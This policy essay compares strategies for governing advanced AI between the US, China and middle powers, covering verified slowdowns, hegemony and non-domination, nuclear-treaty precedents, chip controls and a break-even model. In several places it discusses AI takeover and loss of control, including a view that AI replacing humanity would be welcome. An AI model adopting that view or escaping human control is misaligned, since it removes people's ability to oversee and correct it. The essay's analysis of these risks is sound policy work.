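Every plan for an international halt eventually needs the United States and China to take part. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that called for a "verified slowdown" between them. Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke for the project, said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check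 a company's work without being able to copy its AI. This would take less enforcement than a halt, but it assumes that developers can learn to control superintelligence while they build it.

The two governments, which had first held talks on AI risks in 2024, discussed the subject again that autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios story *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, from December 2026, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

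Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

None of these announcements limits how powerful an AI anyone may train, or lets inspectors into a data centre. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a war if one side mistook an accident for an attack. It might also give officials some practice at exchanging sensitive information, which any of the treaties above would require. But in December 2026, a government that stopped would still have no way to check that the other had stopped.

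### Time or independence

Supporters of a halt want time to learn how to control AI. One downside they accept is that its benefits would arrive later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point to make up for those deaths. That is a small reduction to anyone who takes the danger seriously, and most opponents of a halt don't dispute this, but they either doubt that a halt would last or fear the people who would enforce it.

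The larger drawback of a halt is the enforcement it requires. A halt that leaves each country to regulate itself requires little power over other countries, but it is also the easiest to break. To make a halt hold, somebody must be able to inspect computers, restrict research and punish countries that refuse, until the problem is solved. If this takes 20 years, a treaty between the United States and China would have to survive at least four American presidential elections, and the rest of the world would have to live with whatever the two decide.

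People who would rather spread AI out want to preserve independence, so they avoid putting anyone in charge of the world's computers. In exchange, they accept that dangerous abilities will reach more people, including some who want to use them. They also let the race to build more powerful AI continue. Better vaccines and safer software would be useful under any of the strategies, but they would do little to stop a company from building an AI that nobody could control. Bengio would reduce this danger by restricting the most powerful AI to a few laboratories, but that would sacrifice some of the independence that Buterin wants to protect.

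## Do promised benefits and non-interference make a hegemon less dominating?

Both plans for winning the race promise something to the countries that don't win. Amodei's entente would share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that join it, and Aschenbrenner's deal adds a promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs. Shared medicines could save millions of lives. But for Pettit, whether the giver dominates the recipients depends on what they could do if it changed its mind.

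A promise limits a hegemon's power if a court, a council or the recipients could force the hegemon to keep it. If they could only complain about a breach, the promise lasts only as long as the hegemon wants it to. Neither author explains who would judge whether the hegemon had broken its promise or how anyone would punish it, so both offers depend on the hegemon's goodwill.

### Paying for domination and reducing it

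A poor country might sensibly accept AI benefits from a coalition, but the benefits don't restrain the coalition. They are like higher wages paid to a worker for putting up with a bullying foreman. The wages compensate the worker for the foreman's power, whereas a right to take complaints to a tribunal would reduce that power.

A hegemon's promise of non-interference resembles a foreman's promise to stop bullying his workers. If rivals believed the hegemon, they might take fewer risks in the race. But a government would have to trust the promise enough to give up its most advanced AI now in exchange for good behavior later, when the winner would no longer need anything from that government.

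The break-even formula doesn't distinguish between compensating for domination and reducing it, because d combines everything that the leader's victory adds or takes away. Suppose that American hegemony would destroy 0.3 of the value of a free world, and that generous sharing would restore 0.25. Then d is only 0.05, which is below the original example's limit of 0.075. If the sharing has just a 60% chance of lasting, d rises to 0.15. The sharing would need more than a 90% chance of lasting to justify the bid.

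Even this calculation overstates the benefits of a hegemon, because in a world with several competing AI powers, Indonesia could buy medicines and AI services from whichever offered the best terms. A hegemon's gifts compensate Indonesia only to the extent that they exceed what it would have had without a hegemon.

### One country, four arrangements

Suppose a coalition like Amodei's offers Indonesia new medicines, along with AI services for its hospitals, schools and tax office. In return, Indonesia must vote with the coalition at the United Nations and buy no Chinese AI. After ten years, the services have made the country 25% richer, but it has also closed the systems they replaced. Losing the services overnight would therefore cut its income by 30% and leave it poorer than it was before the deal.

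The table shows what happens if Indonesia then votes against the coalition. Each row adds one protection to those in the row above. The numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | What the coalition can do in response | What still protects the coalition's power |
|---|---|---|
| No recourse | Cut off everything at once, for a 30% loss of income | Control of every service |
| Indonesia has its own chips and copies of the models | Cut off updates and new medicines, for a 10% loss | Control of the next generation of chips and models |
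| Indonesia also has a vote | Suspend supplies only if 27 of the 40 members agree | Influence over the other members |
| Indonesia also has a right of exit | Make a better offer, or watch Indonesia move to another supplier after a three-year notice period | Military superiority |

The medicines are equally good in every row, so the compensation is the same. In the first row, the coalition's generosity has increased its power. Ten years earlier it could threaten Indonesia with little more than withholding a future benefit, but now it can threaten to close the hospitals.

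Having its own chips lets Indonesia refuse small demands, as long as the coalition can't disable them remotely and Indonesians know how to run them. This protection fades as the chips become outdated. A vote protects Indonesia for longer, but how well depends heavily on the voting rule. If a simple majority could suspend supplies, the leader would need the support of only 20 other countries. Under the two-thirds rule, 14 unwilling countries can block a suspension, and the leader has to give its reasons in front of all of them.

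The right of exit is useful only if there is somewhere else to go. Amodei wants life outside the coalition to become less and less attractive, which would make leaving harder even if the rules allowed it. In a unipolar outcome, there might be no other supplier.

A coalition with a decisive advantage could override these protections by force. It could seize the chips, ignore the vote and blockade a country that tried to leave. Indonesia therefore needs its protections in place before anyone has such an advantage, and it needs other powers to remain strong enough to defend those protections. But Aschenbrenner would make his offer once the United States was clearly going to win, when the recipients would have the least to bargain with.

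### What the nuclear bargains delivered

Amodei's model is Atoms for Peace, and Aschenbrenner's is the nuclear nonproliferation regime. Both gave weaker states things they wanted. Under Atoms for Peace, dozens of countries received research reactors and training. Eisenhower also proposed an international agency that would store and distribute nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but suppliers mostly dealt with customers directly, and the agency had no reactor fuel reserve of its own until 2019.

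This left customers dependent on individual governments. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that barred nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and American deliveries to Tarapur stopped in the early 1980s. Congress had a serious reason for the law, but India had no way to appeal against the new terms. India did have a working right of exit, because France agreed to supply the fuel instead, and this kept the power station running.

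The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave countries without nuclear weapons more than Atoms for Peace had. They got a legal right to peaceful nuclear technology, regular conferences where they could raise complaints, and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986. The number has fallen far since, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other.

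In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to enforce the disarmament promise by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Six of them had not accepted the court's authority over such disputes, so those cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the other three, against Britain, India and Pakistan, without ruling on whether anyone had broken the promise, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

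Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons did have one strong source of leverage. The treaty was due to run for only 25 years, so in 1995 they could have refused to extend it without firmer commitments on disarmament. Instead, they agreed to make it permanent in return for a statement of principles and a resolution calling for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which still doesn't exist. An AI agreement with an expiry date would give its weaker members similar leverage, which they would be wise to keep.

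The treaty has been much better at protecting weaker states from one another. Most of them don't have to fear a neighbor's nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's sites. That reduced domination because both countries accepted limits. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner offers such mutual restraint to the countries outside the winning side.

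A promise of non-interference failed to protect Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, while Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. The agreement provided for consultations but set no penalty for breaking it, and Russia could veto any action by the United Nations Security Council. Keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine either, since Moscow controlled the launch codes.

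### A good master or a limited one?

These concerns may seem to matter only if the hegemon behaves badly. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) defends being dominated by something good, though the ruler it considers is a friendly superintelligence rather than a state. It argues against Sparrow's claim that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, so anyone who wants to be free should not want one to exist.

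Luck points out that the same reasoning would give us a reason not to want God to exist, even a perfectly good God who never intervened. Such a God would fail Sparrow's tests because people can't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who would welcome this God should therefore reject part of the argument. Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that we should want to be completely free, and wanting "optimal" freedom instead, meaning as much freedom as possible while still allowing someone to interfere when it is right to do so.

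To support this, Luck imagines that new technology corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its life of luxury. If a friendly superintelligence can't act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. Luck considers the second outcome better, even though humans are less free. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some uncontrolled power over their children because a child can't be raised well without it.

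The alien example shows that somebody should be able to prevent an atrocity, but not that they should answer to nobody. Police officers stop murders and still answer to courts. Luck would presumably reply that humans can't be trusted to supervise whoever restrains them, but the potential victims could also be given a say. Parents are also an imperfect model, because their power is limited by law and ends when the child grows up.

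Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and the argument is even harder to apply to a state. Luck's God knows everything and is good by definition, but American voters can replace their president every four years, and foreigners have no say in the choice.

A hegemon might also treat people well out of self-interest. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and taxes the same villages every year will want them to prosper, while one who is passing through will take everything. By the same reasoning, a patient hegemon could be fairly generous. But this incentive depends on the hegemon needing what its subjects produce, and it may need much less from them once AI can do the work.

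Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Devanshu Singh argue in a 2024 essay that superintelligence might create so much power that no constitutional limit would hold. Republics protected people from despots by limiting power, for example by dividing it among several branches of government. These limits can work without good rulers, but only if nobody is strong enough to ignore them. If the limits failed, people would have to hope for an enlightened despot, which is the situation that republican constitutions are supposed to prevent.

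The disagreement is mostly about whether people should rely on a ruler's good motives or on constitutional limits. Luck's ruler has to have good motives that never change, and everyone else has to be able to know this before it is too late to object. Constitutional limits have to withstand a ruler far more capable than the people enforcing them, but *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that governance theory has always assumed rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Neither approach is therefore reassuring if the ruler is a superintelligence. Limits are safer for a human hegemon, because its leaders will change but it may still need other people and countries to cooperate.

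Deudney's older work describes what such limits could look like between states. He coined the word "negarchy" for an order between anarchy and hierarchy, in which the members restrain one another and no one rules. His main example is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and gave the federal government limited powers. The example also shows how such limits can fail people, since they protected slavery in the southern states until the Civil War. Amodei similarly fears that a balance of power would protect AI-enabled repression.

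Limits might also weaken the leader in its race with China, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues the opposite. It claims that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralization, because an authoritarian state can concentrate power without trouble at home. It concludes that a democracy can spread control of AI among many hands, which its rival can't copy without losing control. But China has already released some of the best AI models that anyone can download, so it can evidently tolerate some openness. The article also accepts that nobody should give strangers the ability to make a pathogen, so somebody has to decide who gets access to the most dangerous abilities.

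### Giving allies a say

A leader could give other countries some power before it wins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies develop the most advanced AI together. Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but the reasoning is plausible. A president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if several governments and companies had to know about it.

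The allies would still have much less power than the word "partnership" suggests. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by simple majority and by financial contribution, and expects the United States to reject all three because they could produce gridlock or leave it outvoted. More likely, the American government would make the decisions and consult the others. The data centres would be in the United States, under American guard.

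Allies would be able to object or leave. Their leaving would hurt the project, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have many good researchers. They might even start a project without the United States. Belfield admits that this threat isn't very credible, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. It would also weaken once the project had succeeded, because the United States might no longer need what its allies could withhold.

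Britain's own weapons did more to secure nuclear cooperation with the United States than Roosevelt's promise did. Britain gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war. Congress ended that cooperation by law in 1946, apparently without knowing about the promise. Britain then built its own bomb, and close cooperation resumed in 1958, the year after it first tested a hydrogen bomb.

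Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had approved their AI regulation. The plan would give China a way to regain access, which current export controls don't. Belfield concedes that it could attract the same complaints of unfairness as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could also be harder to escape than nuclear supply controls, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. India found another supplier of nuclear fuel, but a country cut off from advanced chips might not find another source.

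Two features that engineers could build into these chips show how similar technology can increase or reduce domination:

- With remote enforcement, a chip slows down or stops unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission. If that party were the United States alone, it would have an off switch for Indonesia's hospitals.
- With multiparty control, a large training run can't start until every party has approved it. If the United States used such chips in its own data centres, its allies would have a veto over the development of more powerful AI.

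The veto would stop working if the leader could make chips without the lock or improve its AI enough without a new training run. Even so, it is a much firmer protection than consultation.

Proposals for "strategic benefit-sharing" usually leave control with the giver. The United States might offer other countries AI models that are a generation or more out of date, monitor how recipients use them, or provide access that it could withdraw. These precautions keep dangerous abilities from spreading but leave the recipients dependent. Some proposals therefore distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power, which would include giving other countries a vote on how to develop or use the most advanced AI.

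The form of a benefit matters as well as its size, because a government can cut off an AI doctor overnight but can't take back a vaccine recipe it has published. A country that can't get a vote could at least ask for recipes, factories and trained staff before asking for services.

AI might eventually make promises more reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI could help states make binding commitments. For example, a leader might train its AI to refuse any order that would break a treaty. But according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the governing board of the first AGI project would by default have the final say over its AI's constitution, including any changes to it. That board could remove the treaty rule, so the rule wouldn't bind it. To make the commitment hold, other countries would need some of the votes required for a change and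 a way to check which rules the AI really follows. The same technology could also make a state better at coercion by binding it to carry out its threats.

### What middle powers did in 2026

In June 2026, an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most advanced models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that the company couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Americans lost access too, but only Americans could vote against the government responsible. The episode was a brief example of the situation in the first row of the table above, and it affected allies as well as rivals.

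Membership of an American-led group may also come with conditions. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a Chinese-led AI organization that had launched in July with 29 members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed the Pax Silica declaration. But the wording could also cover a group that Europe, Japan and South Korea formed on their own. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some officials wanted rather than of settled policy.

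Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty" in response. Middle powers would accept that they can't build every part of an AI system themselves, but would secure enough of the important parts to refuse bad terms. They would share expensive projects such as large training runs, keep control of how they use the results, and be able to move their data and software to another supplier. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate the group. This comes close to giving Indonesia its chips, vote and right of exit, except that the members would have to provide these protections themselves.

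They have made a start, on a small scale:

- Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organizations, and is developing AI for robots, factories and other physical systems. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the American government could still restrict its most important supply.
- South Korea is paying several groups of companies to compete to build Korean models. It produced eight notable models in 2025, by its own ministry's account, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China.
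- In July the European Union invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Governments could do more as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to suppliers they could rely on would provide €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the data centres. Long-term orders would also help companies borrow.

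The middle powers have some leverage, since American AI depends on European and Asian chip-making machines, materials and memory. Brookings advises them not to threaten to use it, because Washington could retaliate through chip licenses or security guarantees. This is prudent, but leverage protects a country only if the other side believes it might be used. The better argument for restraint is that both sides can see how a break would hurt them without anyone saying so.

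The plan offers less to poorer countries. Brookings suggests Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries as later members, and members would get access in proportion to what they contributed. A country with little money or technology to offer would gain a third supplier, making it easier to leave the other two, but it might not get a vote.

Even the founders are years from independence. The first European data centres are due to open around the middle of 2028, and Noetra aims to have its main robotics model around the 2030 fiscal year. If one country gains a decisive advantage before then, the founders will have little to bargain with beyond the chip-making machines and memory they already supply.

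## Do the strategies disagree about values or about facts?

The strategists disagree mostly about facts. Without caring any less about freedom, a supporter of the entente would have good reason to oppose it if they came to share Tegmark's pessimism about alignment, and a supporter of a decisive American lead would reconsider if China could reliably sabotage the project. The strategists also disagree about values, since they differ over whose freedom counts. This partly explains why, in most of the strategies, a country like Indonesia can only accept or refuse terms that others have set.

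The table compares six positions. An asterisk marks an inference from the arguments, where the author doesn't say what would change the advice.

| Strategy | Whose domination counts | War | Misalignment | What is unacceptable | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic entente | Autocracies' over anyone, including their own people; democracies' over their own citizens | Military superiority should prevent it | A real risk that a lead leaves time to manage | AI-powered autocracy | A way to make autocracies stop building AI* |
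| Decisive American lead | Mainly China's | A serious danger that a long lead reduces | An extreme danger that a long lead leaves time to manage | Losing the race to a dictatorship | A treaty that nobody could secretly break* |
| Mutual deterrence (MAIM) | One great power's over another | Limited attacks are worth threatening | A reason for rivals to intervene | A strategic monopoly | Inspections good enough to replace threats* |
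| Halt by treaty | The enforcers', as a risk to guard against | Worth risking to prevent extinction | The main danger | Superintelligence that nobody can control | A reliable way to control it |
| Tool AI | Machines' over people, far more than any state's | Nuclear deterrence continues as today | AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it | AGI without a safety guarantee | A numerical safety guarantee |
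| Defensive acceleration | Anyone's, including a friendly government's | Better defenses make it less likely and less deadly | Serious, so people should stay involved at each step | Control of AI by one small group | Evidence that attackers will outpace defenders* |

Almost everything in the last column is a question of fact. Amodei, for example, can't see how anyone could convince autocracies to stop building AI, partly because there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". If somebody invented one, he would lose a main reason for rejecting a halt.

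The strategists also agree more about misalignment than their advice suggests. Tegmark points out in *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that it will stay under control. He also describes a small group whose values do differ. They expect AI to replace humanity and welcome this as the next stage of evolution, so they would not give that outcome a value of zero in the break-even formula. But none of the six positions relies on their view.

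People differ over how much risk is tolerable. Tegmark wants AGI to meet a numerical safety standard, as nuclear reactors do. He puts a reactor's risk of meltdown at below 0.0001% a year. One of his critics in the comments would plausibly support a rule that developers must estimate less than a 1% chance of ending the world. This rule is far looser, and no experiment could show which standard is right.

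### Exchanging beliefs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how a change of belief can change a state's best choice. They start with a payoff table that supporters of racing might accept. Each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

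They first reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because of dangers such as misalignment, misuse and preventive war. Racing is still the best choice, since a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. They then reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3, because being ahead may not bring a decisive advantage. A state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but in their table the incentive to race first disappears because of doubt about that advantage rather than the dangers of a mutual race.

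The break-even formula allows a similar test of the strategies. Suppose everyone shares the value judgments that rule by one's own side would destroy a tenth of the value of a free world (d = 0.1) and that rule by a rival would destroy nine tenths (h = 0.9). Supporters of each strategy then adopt one belief from their opponents. As before, s is the chance that a bid succeeds, r is the chance that a rival dominates if the state abstains, and cU and cP are the risks of catastrophe from bidding and from abstaining. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from the strategists.

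| Strategy | Borrowed belief | What changes | Value before (bid / alternative) | Value after (bid / alternative) | Does the advice reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | Rivals will sabotage the bid | s from 0.9 to 0.5, cU from 10% to 30%, r from 60% to 20% | 0.74 / 0.37 | 0.35 / 0.66 | Yes |
| Deterrence | Sabotage fails | s from 0.5 to 0.8, cU from 30% to 20%, r from 5% to 60%, cP from 20% to 30% | 0.35 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.32 | Yes |
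| Entente | AGI will arrive before anyone can control it | cU from 20% to 70% | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.37 | Yes |
| Halt | A rival will probably dominate | r from 5% to 60% | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.37 | No |

(Where the table gives no other figure, s is 0.8 and cP is 20%. For the halt, cU is 70%.)

**Decisive lead.** In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner already expects rivals to try to disable American data centres, so the only new belief is that they would succeed. But if China can sabotage an American project, the United States can presumably sabotage a Chinese one, which makes abstaining safer. This matters most, because if r stayed at 60%, bidding and abstaining would be almost equally good, at 0.35 and 0.37. With r at 20%, abstaining is far better.

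The formula slightly undervalues the bid here, because it counts every failed bid as a victory for the rival, when sabotage might leave nobody in charge. If the rival had only a 20% chance of dominating after a failed bid, the bid would be worth 0.60, still less than 0.66.

Deterrence could be good advice now but bad advice in ten years, because threatening sabotage only deters if sabotage works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. Deterrence may then become more dangerous, which is why cP rises in the table. They also expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary.

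But a supporter of deterrence who lost faith in sabotage wouldn't have to support a bid for hegemony. They would still reject one if they thought that even their own side's hegemony would destroy more than about 52% of the value of a free world. In that case, they would do better to drop the threats and work for inspections.

**Entente.** Even if Tegmark is right about alignment, abandoning the entente's bid is better only if it makes the world sufficiently safer, which depends on how China responds. If China carried on regardless, as Amodei expects, it could lose control of its own AI and endanger everyone anyway. If the bid carries a 70% risk, abstaining is better only if it lowers the risk below about 52%. At 60%, the entente would still be the better of two terrible options.

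**Halt.** When a bid carries a 70% risk of catastrophe, a high chance of rival hegemony makes a halt much less attractive, but a halt remains the better choice unless the rival is more than about 80% likely to dominate. If the bid's risk falls to 20%, however, the bid becomes the better choice, at 0.59 against 0.37. Someone who stops believing both that a rival is unlikely to dominate and that a bid is very risky ends up agreeing with the entente.

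In a comment on *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark wrote that even if permanent autocracy were much more likely than extinction, it would still be crazy for either the United States or China to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He expected both to build controllable tools instead, while nuclear weapons continued to deter them from conquest. His reply shows why a supporter of a halt might refuse to adopt this belief. If nobody can control superintelligence, a rival that cheats on a halt by building it would raise the risk of catastrophe without becoming a hegemon.

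Another comment suggests that the two sides may disagree even less than they seem to. The overall chance of permanent autocracy equals the chance that people keep control of AI, multiplied by the chance of autocracy if they do. Suppose two people both put the chance of autocracy under human control at 75%. If one thinks people are 90% likely to keep control, their overall estimate will be about 68%. If the other thinks control is only 20% likely, theirs will be 15%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about engineering, even though they seem to disagree about politics.

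If AI turns out to be easier to align, the risk of domination could be higher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that obeys its owners also obeys bad ones. A breakthrough in alignment would therefore weaken Tegmark's case against the entente but give everyone more reason to worry about who runs the entente.

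### What remains when beliefs are equal

Even some disagreements that seem to be about values are partly about facts. Two people may hate dictatorship equally but expect it to last for different lengths of time. Suppose it destroys 90% of each year's value while it lasts, and each of the next thousand years matters equally. A permanent dictatorship would then destroy 90% of the total value (h = 0.9), while one that collapses after a century would destroy only 9% (h = 0.09). Three differences would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts.

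People who agree on every probability can still give opposite advice if they disagree about whether domination by their own side is bad. In the original example, abstaining is worth 0.656. The bid is worth 0.704 to someone who sees nothing wrong with their own side's domination, so they would advise bidding. It is worth only 0.64 to someone who thinks that domination would destroy a tenth of the value of a free world, so they would advise abstaining.

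The answer depends on whose losses matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing is in a nation's interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world. Suppose American hegemony would cost each American 2% of the value of living in a free world, and each foreigner 30%. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so the average loss, d, is about 0.29 if everyone counts equally and 0.02 if only Americans count. It falls below the original limit of 0.075 only if each foreigner counts less than about a hundredth as much as an American.

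This difference matters less to someone who is very afraid of the rival. If h is 0.9 and r is 0.6, the limit rises to 0.45, and a person could give every foreigner full weight and still support the bid. Values determine the advice mainly when the facts make the options nearly equal.

**Does repression inside a rival state count as much as rule from abroad?** Amodei counts both as harms. He also raises a possible stronger position, that in an age of powerful AI "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept". His company, Anthropic, similarly warns that if authoritarian regimes lead in AI, things are less likely to go well for "those regimes' own citizens or anyone else".

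*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. It adds that arming against a country that isn't aggressive could start the conflict Amodei wants to avoid.

The reply is right that a government can oppress its own people without threatening any other country's, but that repression is still a harm. The question is whether preventing it can justify seeking superiority over another state. Pettit would also find aggression too narrow a test, because a state with unchecked power over others dominates them even if it is peaceful, whether that state is the United States or China.

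How much weight someone gives to repression can change the advice. When autocratic spheres made a world without a hegemon worth only 0.8, a supporter of a bid that ended the repression could accept a d of up to 0.25. Giving the repression half as much weight lowers that limit to about 0.16, and giving it no weight lowers the limit to 0.075. Someone with a d of 0.2 would therefore support the bid if they gave repression full weight, but oppose it if they gave repression half weight or none.

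Some people would refuse to dominate others no matter how dangerous refusing became, but none of the six positions clearly includes such a rule about foreign states. Amodei comes closest, but only in domestic policy, where he treats his bans on mass surveillance and propaganda as fixed limits. Abroad, he accepts power over other governments for the sake of security.

It is less clear whether he would keep those limits in every emergency. He warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state, so he evidently wouldn't give them up easily. But he doesn't say what he would do if mass surveillance were the only way to stop an engineered plague.

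People who accept trade-offs between these outcomes can still disagree about how much weight to give each one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, but they leave this out of their payoff tables. Including it could change the advice completely. If the danger of extinction made a mutual race worth −1 to each state, and being left behind were still worth 0, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival was certain to race. Someone who preferred extinction to foreign rule would conclude from the same probabilities that the state should race.

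### Which facts could anyone measure?

Many of the facts that separate the strategies are still unknown. *AI and International Security*, a February 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, lists the technical questions whose answers would most help people reason about AI and relations between states. It draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict the future. OpenAI has an interest in how governments see AI, but the list is useful whichever strategy is right.

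One question is how much AI will speed up military science. Suppose that from 2030, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would face a century's worth of advances at the earlier pace. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned nuclear-armed Columbia-class submarines goes on its first patrol, the technology for finding them could be far beyond what their designers expected. The size of the speedup therefore affects whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which Aschenbrenner expects and Fearon doubts.

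Researchers could measure part of this by giving some laboratories the best AI models, withholding them from others and comparing the results. Pruet and colleagues say very few measurements exist of how much AI accelerates science, and call for large, careful studies. Such studies could show whether sensors are improving faster, but not whether a surprise attack on every submarine at once would succeed.

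Another question is whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly as developers use more resources. If they arrive gradually, a country that is behind can tolerate the leader's progress, which weakens the case for both a decisive lead and MAIM.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might have to be far ahead, say at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Developers can measure how abilities grow with computing power, which would be some evidence on this question. But steady growth in an AI's abilities could produce a jump in military power. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. If one side's AI can look a few steps further ahead than the other's, it may suddenly be able to set traps that the other can't see.

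Governments also don't know how far an advantage in computing power becomes an advantage in national power. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would help:

- **National Inference Compute** would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain.
- **Compute Mobilization Latency** would measure how long a government needs to turn the country's computing power to a national purpose.

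A country with more chips might be slower to use them in a crisis. The number of chips each country has and how quickly it could use them are among the easiest facts on the list to estimate, at least for countries that report honestly. They would help show whether an American lead in chips makes a bid for domination more likely to succeed, but not how the United States would use its power.

Secrecy matters most to deterrence and to any treaty. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to work out protected information from public clues, and whether it will make important discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders see almost nothing. Both could happen, so old secrets might become harder to keep while new projects became harder to detect. Governments could test how hard detection is by having one team hide an AI project while another tries to find it. If the searchers usually failed,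 MAIM and a halt would both look much weaker.

Security is easier to test, because a company can hire people to break in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels. A company at the highest level can resist top-priority attacks by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Low security weakens the decisive-lead strategy, because rivals could steal the leader's technology, but it makes a threat of sabotage more credible.

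OpenAI's list omits two of the most important facts, including whether developers can keep control of superintelligence. Tests on existing models may be weak evidence about this. Even if tests show that an AI is unsafe, the finding is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping its development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue.

The other is how a winner would treat everyone else. Both d and h depend on this, so better measurements of AI can't settle them.

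Some answers could also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability", because governments are reluctant to take actions with serious downsides while experts disagree. A study showing that a small lead would be decisive could end that stability and might make war more likely, as Clark warned.
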